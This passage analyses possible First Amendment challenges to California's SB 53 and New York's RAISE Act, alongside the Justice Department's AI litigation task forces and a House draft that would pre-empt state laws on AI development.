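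xAI's suit over AB 2013 and X's suit against New York were both filed within days of the challenged law taking effect. A challenge to the RAISE Act on the same timing would come around 1 January 2027. However, a cautious developer has a reason to wait, because the Ninth Circuit may soon answer much of the First Amendment question in xAI's case, with xAI paying for the litigation.

A court could also rule on whether these duties are constitutional without a separate lawsuit challenging them. If California sought a penalty under SB 53, the developer could argue in its defense that the duty it broke was unconstitutional. Even a company that supported the law might make that argument when facing a fine.

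### What the federal government might do

President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which aimed to discourage and challenge state AI laws, told the Commerce Department to identify those that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A critic could easily put SB 53 in that category. A Department of Justice memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), then set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court.

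The Department of Justice (DOJ) has so far opposed other state AI laws, in Colorado and Minnesota, that are not about catastrophic risk. Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) says the department's intervention there was apparently its first such move since the order. In August the DOJ filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026).

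The department would also be poorly placed to bring a speech claim, because a developer's right not to speak belongs to the developer. In Colorado the department relied on equal protection. A 1964 civil rights statute lets the Attorney General join private suits that raise certain equal protection claims, but it does not cover speech claims. The department could oppose SB 53 by filing a supporting brief in a company's case, or by suing on the theory that the state is interfering with interstate commerce or federal policy.

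The Justice Department's priorities may also be changing. A memo of 13 October replaced the January team with a Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its open matters and staff. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the task force will coordinate the department's civil AI lawsuits and advise on ways to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". But ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* (2026) says that Stephen Weiss, one of its leaders, described plans to strengthen routine reporting on AI risks and press companies to maintain internal safeguards. If the administration wants such reports, it would have trouble explaining why a state may not ask for them. Its lawyers may soon have to take a position, because the Supreme Court has asked for the government's views on Oregon's drug-price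 reports.

Congress is a more direct threat to the state laws than the department. The House draft of June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws that target the development of AI models. Governor Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*), and the draft would supply that framework. Developers could still bring the same compelled-speech claims against a federal duty to disclose catastrophic risks. But the federal government would have a single statute to defend, and the ruling would not depend on which state a developer chose to sue.
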